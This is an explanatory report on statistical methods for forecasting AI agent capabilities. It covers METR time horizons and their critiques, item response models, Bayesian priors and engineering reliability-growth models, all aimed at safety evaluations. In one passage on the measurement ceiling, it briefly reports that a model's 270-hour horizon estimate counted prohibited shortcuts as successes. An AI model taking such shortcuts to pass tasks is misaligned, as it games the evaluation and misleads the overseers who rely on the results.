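An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

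Errors that affect only the long tasks can distort the growth rate more, because these tasks determine the horizons of the newest models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the other times were all double their true values, the latest horizons could be up to double theirs, which would add a false doubling at the end of the trend. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short.

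Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 21-fold at the first rate and about 48-fold at the second.

The starting date matters even more. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, these rates would give 13-fold, 48-fold and about 300-fold growth. Adding tasks can reduce the error in each rate, but it can't show which period best predicts future growth.

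Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian kept a shared slope but replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve estimated from all 26 models. The curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 of their scores. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They do not dispute the exponential trend in the data, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day.

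### Can the suite rank neighbouring models?

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 all had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the suite then had only 14 tasks. A model could gain a noticeably longer horizon by solving one or two more of them. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could also train for them, even unintentionally. With so few tasks, the fitted curve could also give strange results. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and failed all six lasting two to four hours, yet the curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

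The essay also argued that the exponential trend was almost built into the method, because the author could reproduce it from each model's average score without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee replied in the comments that many other curves give the same trend, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and average scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length and got a similar trend with wider intervals.

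These replies answer the objection to the curve but also support the essay's point about average scores. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each AI a general ability score, and these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). The time horizon in practice measures general ability on the suite, expressed in hours.

METR's staff largely accept the criticism about precision. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a METR note in January 2026 that he did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. He defends the long-run growth rate, which depends on horizons that span several orders of magnitude. Comparisons between two models are also a little more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both attempt the same tasks.

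The trend can be firm even when the ranking of individual models is not. Suppose 11 models are released at equal intervals over three years, their true horizons double every 4.3 months, and each estimate has an independent error with a 95% range from half to twice the true value. The 95% interval for the doubling time is then about 3.9 to 4.9 months. But if one model's true horizon is 20% longer than another's, their estimates will be in the wrong order 36% of the time. Even for consecutive models, whose true horizons differ by a factor of 1.8, the order will be wrong 12% of the time.

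The larger suite narrowed Opus 4.5's interval from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. The upper bound was still about four times the lower, and the next models were already close to the limit of what the suite could measure.

### The ceiling

A time horizon can be estimated well only if the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than it. When a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, its results cover only the top of the curve, and the 50% point has to be extrapolated. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 30-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 95 hours if the curve's slope is 1.2, but about 300 hours if the slope is 0.6. If the model solved every task, there would be no finite estimate, just as there is none for a cyber range that no model has completed.

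METR reached this limit in early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, weeks after METR expanded it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, although no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted prohibited shortcuts as successes, is at least nine times the length of the longest task the model attempted.

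Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive to build and time, and many projects that take people weeks also involve working with others, which the suite does not test. On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks that software can check, but models did worse when the work required judgment. For example, METR researchers asked them to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

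### Inferring difficulty from the models' own results

Timing people is the slowest part of METR's method, and Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid it for new tasks. They estimated difficulty and ability together, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but for individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks. In their model, which comes from educational testing and is called item response theory, the probability that model j solves task i is:

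p = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ shows how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The estimates use only a table of which models solved which tasks. Liu and colleagues then compared the difficulties with human times for METR's original 170 tasks. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.3.

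This line converts the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time. On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human team needed. The correlation was weaker than on METR's tasks, with an R² of 0.45. The method also gave an exponential trend, in which the 50% horizon doubled about every six months.

This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, though Liu and colleagues describe it as independent. METR's tasks are among those in the table, and METR's human times set the scale. The new evidence is that results from other benchmarks fit the same scale reasonably well. The order of the leading models still depended on the mix of tests, since *BRIDGE* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro and the Epoch Capabilities Index did the reverse.

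*BRIDGE* can't place a dangerous task on the scale until a model has solved it, but evaluators most need a forecast before that happens. Liu and colleagues excluded Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because failures alone do not show how difficult a task is. They also counted a METR task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts. A record like Mythos Preview's three completions of The Last Ones in ten trials would therefore count as a failure.

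### From the average task to one dangerous task

Pooling tasks helps because the tasks a model sometimes solves have the most weight in a logistic fit. For Opus 4.6, a 12-hour task has about 13 times the weight of a one-minute task, which the model almost always solves. A suite with a wide range of difficulty includes informative tasks for every model, so even models that never completed The Last Ones can contribute to the trend.

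The pooled curve describes the average task of a given length, and individual tasks can differ greatly from that average. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. For a task as long as The Last Ones (20 hours), Opus 4.6's curve predicts a 42% success rate. If that rate applied to every 20-hour task, the chance of ten failures in ten attempts would be only 0.4%. If tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon divide as they did for GPT-5, the chance of ten failures is at least one in three, so the model's actual score of 0 out of 10 is not surprising.

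A forecaster who uses human time to predict when models will cross a threshold assumes that the dangerous task is as hard for models as the average task that takes humans equally long. If The Last Ones is really as hard for models as an average 80-hour task, then at METR's doubling time of 131 days the crossing would come almost nine months later than predicted. Errors could be larger for tasks unlike those in the suite. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and even a factor of 40 would mean a delay of almost two years. AISI's separate horizon for hacking exercises is closer in subject matter, but a single range can still be much easier or harder than the average exercise.

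The pooled curve also can't show how quickly success on one task will rise. With Opus 4.6's slope, the horizon must grow about 1,500-fold for the success rate on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 10% to 90%. This would take almost four years at 131 days per doubling, or almost two years if the slope were twice as steep. In the logistic fit to The Last Ones, the same rise takes a little over two months. That fit is imprecise, but a difference like this is expected because the pooled curve combines many tasks that models learn to solve at different times, so the average can rise slowly even if success on the dangerous task rises abruptly. Forecasters can use the suite to estimate the pace of general progress, but they need results from the dangerous task itself, or very similar ones, to estimate its difficulty and how fast success on it will rise.

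## What does a Bayesian model add, and how much of its forecast is prior?

A Bayesian model can use a small number of trials to estimate the probability that the next AI model will cross a threshold, even if no AI model has succeeded yet. It can also make a noisy estimate more stable by using results from related tasks and earlier AI models. But when each AI model gets only ten or so trials, the forecast depends mostly on how much the analyst assumed the success rate usually rises between generations. If an AI model succeeds 5% of the time, one reasonable assumption gives a 10% chance that its successor will reach 50%, and another gives a 26% chance.

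### Trials, tasks and AI models

A hierarchical model describes the results in layers, and each layer has its own source of variation. For AI model j on task i, a simple version is:

kᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − dᵢ, with dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

aⱼ ~ Normal(α + βxⱼ, τ²)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". The first line describes chance variation between repeated trials of one task. In the second line, aⱼ is the AI model's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the spread of difficulties. The third line assumes the AI models' abilities follow a trend in release date x, with scatter τ around it. An ordinary logistic regression fixes τ at zero. The analyst also chooses priors for α, β, σ and τ.

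More trials reduce only the uncertainty in the first layer. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With ten tasks, the standard error of the estimated average is 15 percentage points with one run per task, 9 with ten runs per task, and 8 even with unlimited runs. More trials also don't reduce the uncertainty in the third layer, because repeated trials of the same few AI models cannot show how widely models scatter around the trend.

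### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each AI model's success rate from its own trials alone and giving all AI models one shared rate. It moves each estimate towards the value predicted from the rest of the data, and moves it further when the AI model has few trials or when AI models usually lie close to the trend.

Suppose an AI model succeeds in 3 of 10 trials, and the trend predicts 15%. On the log-odds scale, the result has a standard error of about 0.7. If AI models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is about 24%. With 30 successes in 100 trials, the estimate would be 29%, because the AI model's own results would carry much more weight. With the original 10 trials and a standard deviation of only 0.3, it would be 17%.

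Pulling estimates toward what the prior expects makes them more accurate on average, but it can hide a real breakthrough. After only a few trials, an AI model that is far better than its predecessors looks like an ordinary one that got lucky, and a prior that expects little scatter between models will pull its estimate down. In a safety evaluation, underestimating a capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

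### HiBayES and small samples

AISI's researchers built a software package for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends the models even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and recommends reporting probabilities instead of single scores. If a safety threshold is 25%, for example, there is no good reason to treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and one of 25.1% as dangerous. With a uniform prior, a score of 3 out of 10 gives a 71% probability that the true rate is above 25% and an 11% probability that it is above 50%.

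The paper's small-sample example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four AI models, some run at several levels of reasoning effort, made about ten attempts at each task. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

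GAIA had few runs per task but 11,650 in total. That is very different from a cyber range with ten runs per AI model and no similar tasks to borrow information from. None of the paper's three examples follows a capability across model generations, so they do not test the trend layer.

A prior can strongly affect estimates from a small sample. In the first example in Luettgau and colleagues' paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly, a difference of about 1.8 in log-odds. The prior assumed that subjects typically differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, but it had little effect on the estimates because there were thousands of answers. If the scores had been 5 of 10 and 8 of 10, the same prior would have put the two estimated rates less than a percentage point apart.

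The paper treats two AI models as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is also unsafe when an AI model has few trials. With ten trials, its interval is so wide that it can easily contain the interval of a better-tested AI model, even if their true rates are far apart.

A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of results. This stability is useful, but a strong prior also keeps estimates stable, so it does not prove that they are accurate.

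### The chance that the next generation crosses

Bayesian software produces thousands of posterior draws, each a set of values that is plausible given the data and the priors. For each draw, an analyst takes the current AI model's log-odds of success, adds a jump drawn from the distribution of generational jumps, and converts the sum to a success rate for the next generation. The forecast probability is the share of draws in which that rate exceeds the threshold.

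If the current rate is known and the jumps follow a bell curve, the calculation needs no software. A rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, so reaching 50% takes a jump of 2.94. If jumps have mean m and standard deviation s, the probability is:

P(crossing) = 1 − Φ((2.94 − m) / s)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An average jump of m = 1 in log-odds would raise the success rate from 5% to about 12.5%. If the jump's standard deviation s is 1.5, the chance of reaching 50% is 10%. That chance rises to 26% if s doubles to 3, or if s stays at 1.5 and m rises to 2.

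In practice, evaluators do not know the current rate. The table compares a known rate of 5% with a record of ten failures. In the second case, the analyst also needs a prior on the rate.

| Information about the current AI model | Chance of crossing, jumps with s = 1.5 | Chance of crossing, jumps with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate known to be 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 0 of 10, uniform prior | 16% | 28% |
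| 0 of 10, Jeffreys prior | 9% | 19% |

Choosing between the uniform and Jeffreys priors hardly changed the interval for 3 successes in 10. After ten failures, the forecast is 9% under one prior and 16% under the other, because ten trials are too few to distinguish a success rate of 3% from one of 0.03%, and crossing the threshold is much more likely from the higher rate.

An analyst would learn little about the size of the jumps from another 12 trials. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to s = 1.5 and s = 3, which makes the chance of a crossing from 5% about 18%. The next AI model then gets 12 trials. The table shows how its score would change the weights and the analyst's forecast for another AI model starting from 5%.

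| Score of the next AI model | Weight on s = 3 | New forecast from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 55% | 19% |
| 3 of 12 | 37% | 16% |
| 12 of 12 | 95% | 25% |

Only the extreme result is strong evidence about s, and by then the crossing has already happened. GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy was such a result.

A longer series of AI models still leaves s, the spread of the jumps between models, uncertain. Six models supply only five jumps. Even if the models' true rates were known exactly and the jumps had an observed standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for s would be 0.9 to 4.3. With ten trials per model, the jumps themselves are also uncertain. An observed jump from 10% to 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 in log-odds, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 1.5.

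### Four curves for METR's data

METR's suite has far more data than a cyber range, but the prior still matters for long forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026) fitted a Bayesian version of the item response model that Liu and colleagues used in *BRIDGE* to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. In Moss's version, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random term because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

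In Moss's model, the ability of AI systems follows a curve over release date, with scatter around it. Moss fitted the abilities and the trend together, so uncertainty about the abilities carries over into the trend. METR instead estimates each time horizon first and then fits a trend to the estimates.

Moss tried four shapes for the curve. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic means accelerating growth, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve eventually levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years under each curve. Moss links the 125-year level to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

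| Shape | One month: mean (95% interval) | 125 years: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months at the lower threshold and by 31 months at the higher one. At 125 years, each curve's 95% interval excludes the other's mean. Reporting only one curve's interval would leave out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of curve. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exact.

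The doubling time for the straight line was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own estimate.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that data were available back to 2019, and expected some of the curves to fit the earlier years badly. When Moss added the older AI models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted poorly around a visible bend in the trend.

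### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He distinguished a typical horizon, based on a task of average difficulty for its length, from a marginal one, based on a random task of that length. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are harder by 2.5 in log-odds and the other half are easier by the same amount. Its success rates on the two halves are 25% and 98%, which average 61%. The typical 80% horizon is therefore one hour, but the marginal one must be shorter. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the harder and easier tasks balance.

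The marginal horizon is more useful for predicting success on a new task, and METR's statisticians agreed. Moss had assumed that METR reported the typical horizon, but Kwa replied that METR's curve is closer to marginal because it is fitted to all trials of all tasks near a given length, hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty, so it could not have produced a typical horizon. For the newest AI model in the first version of the post, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal horizon.

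Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models, so two Bayesian analyses of similar data moved the estimate in opposite directions. Barry suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times were only expert estimates. Moss used one spread of difficulty for all tasks, so errors in those estimates made tasks of the same length look more unequal in difficulty than they were. Barry calculated the horizon for tasks that people had been timed on.

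Moss conceded that METR's method was not typical, but did not accept that it was marginal either, because METR does not explicitly average over difficulties. Moss also said that estimates of 80% horizons would depend heavily on the prior until someone modelled the human times properly.

Later evidence supports METR's position on the size of the error. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly average over difficulties, and their success curves for the strongest AI models nearly match those of a simple logistic model with a shared slope. A tenfold overstatement is therefore unlikely, though METR's 80% horizons could still be wrong by a factor of two.

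The dispute matters less for forecast dates than for estimates of current capability. In Moss's model, switching from typical to marginal delays the forecast date for reaching 80% success on one-month tasks by 20 months with the straight line and by 11 months with the quadratic.

### Averaging over models

When several curves fit equally well, an analyst can give each a weight and combine their forecasts. In Bayesian model averaging, a curve's weight is its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data, rescaled so the weights total one. Stacking chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions of held-out results. Moss described a simpler case, in which someone who believes in accelerating growth gives equal weight to the quadratic and the power law. The two curves' average date for a 125-year horizon at 50% success is March 2030. Adding the straight line with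 equal weight moves the average to about the end of 2030.

Adding the saturating curve makes an average crossing date meaningless, because some of the weight is on the horizon never reaching 125 years. Forecasters should instead give the probability of a crossing by a given date. With a quarter of the weight on saturation, that probability can't rise much above 75% for any date, and this limit comes almost entirely from the analyst's choice of weights.

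The result also depends on which curves are included. Korenblit added a trend made of two straight lines to Moss's set. The best break was in early 2024, after which the slope was more than seven times steeper, and this curve received 64% of the stacking weight. It describes the past better than any single smooth curve, but it does not show whether another break is coming. Held-out tests of this kind usually remove results from within the period studied, so they mainly measure how well a curve describes that period and barely test extrapolation.

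### Checking and stating the prior

Evaluators can find out how much of a forecast comes from the prior with a sensitivity check, which means rerunning the analysis with different priors. For the AI model at 5%, the chance of a crossing is 10% or 26%, depending on the assumed spread of jumps. Evaluators should also vary the shape of the distribution. If jumps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which rules out declines, the chance is 5%.

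Another check is to compare the posterior with the prior. Moss fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite on some date, and the posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior. A reader shown only the resulting date and interval would have thought they came from the data. Moss did no sensitivity analysis for the other curves, expecting the priors to matter little with so much data. That is probably true of the current growth rate, but not of the choice of curve. AI coding agents chose the priors, which is another reason to test them.

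Before looking at the data, an analyst can run a prior predictive check, which means simulating results from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible. For example, a prior in which jumps between generations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 implies a 37% chance that the next generation is worse than the current one. An evaluator who finds that too high should change the prior before seeing the new scores. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this check, which would show that a prior like the one in their first example is too narrow for ten trials.

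Luettgau and colleagues defend Bayesian methods against the objection that priors are subjective. They argue that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that conventional methods also make assumptions, often without stating them. METR's software made such an assumption until March 2026. When fitting each success curve, it subtracted a penalty for steep slopes, which is mathematically the same as using a bell-curve prior centred on a slope of zero. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the penalty a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

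The defence is sound, but a stated prior can still be wrong. To improve the prior on jumps, evaluators need evidence from outside the short record. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the posterior from each evaluation as a starting point for later ones, and using one AI model's results to predict those of another from the same developer. For a cyber range, evaluators could estimate the spread of jumps, s, from dozens of shorter hacking exercises that several generations have attempted. Those jumps would not be independent, since a strong new AI model improves on many exercises at once, and a 32-step intrusion may improve more abruptly than a short exercise. Even so, the exercises would provide better evidence about s than a dozen more trials on the range.

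## Can engineering's reliability-growth models be carried over to AI agents?

Only parts of reliability-growth models carry over to AI agents. Engineers built them for products that improve because testers find faults and designers fix them. Most assume that improvement slows over time, but AI agents can fail a hard task for several generations and then improve quickly. If four successive AI models succeed in 0, 0, 3 and 6 of ten trials, the best-known reliability model forecasts a 38% success rate for the next one, although the latest scored 60%. Simpler tools from the same field, such as tests for a trend, remain useful.

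### Test, fix and test again

A new missile or engine usually has many faults. Engineers test a prototype, work out why it failed, redesign the faulty part and test again. Reliability growth is the rise in the product's true reliability over these rounds. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) surveys decades of statistical models of the process, starting with a 1956 paper on guided missiles. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that the early rounds usually bring the largest gains because frequent faults tend to show up first, and fixing one prevents more failures than fixing a rare fault.

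To apply reliability-growth models to AI agents, an analyst treats each model generation as a stage of testing, a missing skill as a fault, further training as the repair, and the success rate as the reliability.

Engineers worry about overestimating reliability, so the standard methods give a lower confidence limit. When an AI agent's task is breaking into a network, the dangerous error is underestimating its success rate, so the evaluator needs an upper limit instead.

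### Duane, Crow and the power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failure rates for jet engines, aircraft generators and other equipment. The cumulative failure rate (all failures so far, divided by all test time so far) fell along a nearly straight line when both axes were logarithmic. If N(t) is the number of failures by time t, the line is:

ln(N(t)/t) = ln λ − α ln t

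This is the same as a power law:

N(t) = λt^β, with β = 1 − α

An exponent β below 1 means that failures are becoming rarer, and an exponent of 1 means no change.

Duane had described a pattern, and in 1974 Crow turned it into a statistical model, often called Crow-AMSAA after a US Army agency. It assumes that failures occur at random and independently, at a rate that changes smoothly with test time:

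ρ(t) = λβt^(β − 1)

The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), the standard US military handbook, gives an example with two prototypes that failed 45 times in 300 hours of testing. The estimated β is 0.83. The average time between failures was 6.7 hours over the whole test. The model's estimate for the end of the test is 8.1 hours, with a 90% interval of 5.7 to 11.9 hours, so the upper bound is about twice the lower even with 45 failures.

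Extrapolating the curve is controversial even for hardware. In the NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones found that most data show a brief period of frequent failures followed by a long period at a constant low rate, but the power law predicts improvement for as long as testing continues.

### Goel-Okumoto and a finite number of faults

Goel and Okumoto's model, published in 1979 for software, assumes a limited supply of faults. If a is the expected total and testers find each remaining fault at rate b, the expected number found by time t is:

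N(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure rate is b(a − N(t)), so it is proportional to the number of faults left. Rosner had proposed the same relationship at IBM in 1961. Under this model, testing eventually finds every fault, and the failure rate falls by the same fraction in each period of equal length.

### Models for trials that pass or fail

The models above use test time, but a rocket launch either succeeds or fails. Models for such one-shot systems most closely match the records of AI agent trials.

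Lloyd and Lipow's 1962 model gives the success rate in stage k as:

pₖ = p_max − a/k

The success rate approaches the ceiling p_max in shrinking steps. It rises by a/2 from the first stage to the second, then by a/6 to the third and by a/12 to the fourth.

Crow's discrete model of 1983 applies the power law to counts of trials. If Tᵢ is the total number of trials up to the end of stage i, the expected number of failures by then is λTᵢ^β. The probability of failure in a stage with nᵢ trials is therefore:

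fᵢ = (λTᵢ^β − λTᵢ₋₁^β) / nᵢ

The Department of Defense handbook fits this model to a system tested in four versions, with 14 to 20 trials each. The estimated success rates are 67%, 77%, 79% and 81%. The model suits records like this one, from a product that already works most of the time and improves more slowly with each version.

The Gompertz curve, which Virene applied to reliability in 1968, is S-shaped:

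pₖ = a × b^(c^k)

Here a is the ceiling, and b and c are between 0 and 1. The success rate can stay near zero for several stages, rise quickly and then level off. It always rises fastest when it reaches 37% of the ceiling. According to Hall, a 1994 paper added a fourth parameter because this fixed inflection point kept the curve from fitting many S-shaped records.

### Four generations with ten trials each

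Suppose four successive AI models attempt a task ten times each and succeed 0, 0, 3 and 6 times. The cumulative failures are 10, 20, 27 and 31. A power law through the first and last of these totals has the exponent:

β = ln(31/10) / ln(40/10) = 0.816

The curve predicts 10 × 5^0.816, or 37.2, failures after fifty trials. That is 6.2 more than the 31 already seen, so the forecast success rate for the fifth model is 38%.

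Fitting Crow's discrete model by maximum likelihood gives almost the same answer, with an exponent of 0.81 and a forecast of 39%. The National Academies note that nearly all reliability-growth models lack a simple formula for confidence intervals, but an analyst can calculate a profile-likelihood interval, as for the crossing dates of a logistic curve. The 95% interval for the fifth model is 21% to 58%, which is entirely below the fourth model's score of 60%.

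The table compares the fitted curves. The Lloyd-Lipow column shows a least-squares fit using the formulas in ReliaWiki's *Lloyd-Lipow*, an engineering reference page. The Gompertz curves have a ceiling fixed at 100% or 70% and pass exactly through the last two scores.

| Generation | Observed | Power law | Goel-Okumoto | Lloyd-Lipow | Gompertz, ceiling 100% | Gompertz, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
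| 1 | 0% | 0% | −12% | −8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 24% | 15% | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | 31% | 36% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 51% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 (forecast) | – | 38% | 63% | 43% | 81% | 68% |

The power law predicts its largest gain, 24 percentage points, between the first two generations, followed by gains of 7, 4 and 3 points. The observed gains were 0, 30 and 30 points. Because the power law's gains must shrink with each generation, it can fit this record only by predicting too many successes in early generations and too few in later ones. Under the power law, the success rate would take more than 200 generations to reach 70%.

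Lloyd-Lipow has the same problem, and its estimated ceiling is 56%, which the fourth model has exceeded. The Goel-Okumoto fit implies about 11 failures in the first ten trials, which is impossible, although its forecast looks more reasonable.

Of the four models, only the Gompertz curve has the right shape. But its forecast, like a logistic curve's, depends on a ceiling that the scores so far can't determine.

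The analyst would not have discovered the power law's poor forecast from the handbook's standard goodness-of-fit test, which compares expected and observed failures in each stage. The statistic for this record is 1.7, and the test rejects the model only above 6.0. Including successes in the comparison raises the statistic to 5.8, which still passes. With ten trials per generation, a model can pass the test and still forecast poorly.

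### Where the record starts

The forecasts also depend on how many early failures the analyst includes. One ReliaWiki example drops the three failures that begin a series of trials, on the grounds that the test starts once reliability is neither 0 nor 100%. In the record above, dropping the first generation raises the Lloyd-Lipow forecast for the next model from 43% to 60%, and dropping the first two raises it to 70%.

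The Department of Defense handbook recommends a similar adjustment for Crow's discrete model when the estimated success rate in the first stage is zero. One option is to group the early trials so that the first group contains a success. If the first three generations form one group, with 27 failures in 30 trials, the forecast rises from 38% to 65%. The handbook warns that such groupings affect the result and says analysts should treat the reasons for them as part of the assessment.

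Unlike an engineering programme, which starts with a first prototype, a series of AI models has no natural starting point, because evaluators can always test another old model that fails every time. Each one adds ten failures and lowers the power-law forecast, although it provides almost no information about the newest model.

### Do the other assumptions hold?

In engineering, testing helps cause improvement because each failure shows the designers what to fix, so the power law measures progress in test time or trials. An AI model improves through its developer's training, not through evaluators' trials. If the fourth model in the illustration had attempted the task forty times and again succeeded in 60% of its trials, the hand calculation would forecast 55% for the next ten trials instead of 38%. The extra trials would change the forecast by moving the curve further along its scale, even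 though the models would be the same.

Missing skills also differ from most engineering faults. A typical fault makes some trials fail, so fixing it immediately raises the success rate. A missing skill can make every run of a long intrusion fail, so several zeros followed by a rapid rise are to be expected in an agent's record, though they would be unusual for a product late in development.

The reliability models also assume that test conditions stay the same. The Department of Defense handbook says its power-law model is for tracking a system within one phase of testing and will not fit if a redesign causes a large jump in reliability. A new AI generation can bring a large jump, and evaluators often change the token budget or agent software at the same time. The handbook's 2009 edition was also not intended to cover software reliability growth, according to EverySpec, an online library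 of standards.

Reliability-growth models assume that successive versions belong to one product, but published records of AI agents usually combine models from several developers. GPT-5.5, for example, was not a repaired version of Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, only the two Mythos Preview checkpoints came from the same line of development, and two points are too few to both fit a reliability-growth curve and check the fit.

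The models also assume that repairs do not introduce new faults. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a paper on security flaws, argues that models with a fixed pool of faults are less suitable for software with frequent releases, because each release can add flaws. Retraining an AI model can likewise weaken a skill or make the model refuse more often. This may explain some of the cases in which AISI found a newer model doing worse on a task than its predecessor.

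CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, advises against using a growth curve to assess the latest version or to extrapolate when the curve fits poorly because the versions differ too much. That advice rules out most forecasts of this kind for AI agents.

### Published uses on AI systems

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review by Pan, Hong and Xie, treats retraining, policy changes and tighter permissions as repairs. Its main example is an analysis of 479 occasions when driverless cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, but Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. Waymo's decline was marginally significant under a Poisson model, but not once the analysis allowed for more variation than that model assumes.

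In another example from the review, researchers retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures. They counted each misclassification as a failure and fitted software reliability-growth models to the counts. Both examples concern a system failing at its intended job rather than showing a dangerous capability.

Pan and colleagues say that the same methods could work for agents that use tools, but that the necessary records do not yet exist. Each failure would have to be logged with the software version and the amount of use, measured in task-hours or tool calls. An analyst needs the amount of use to calculate a failure rate.

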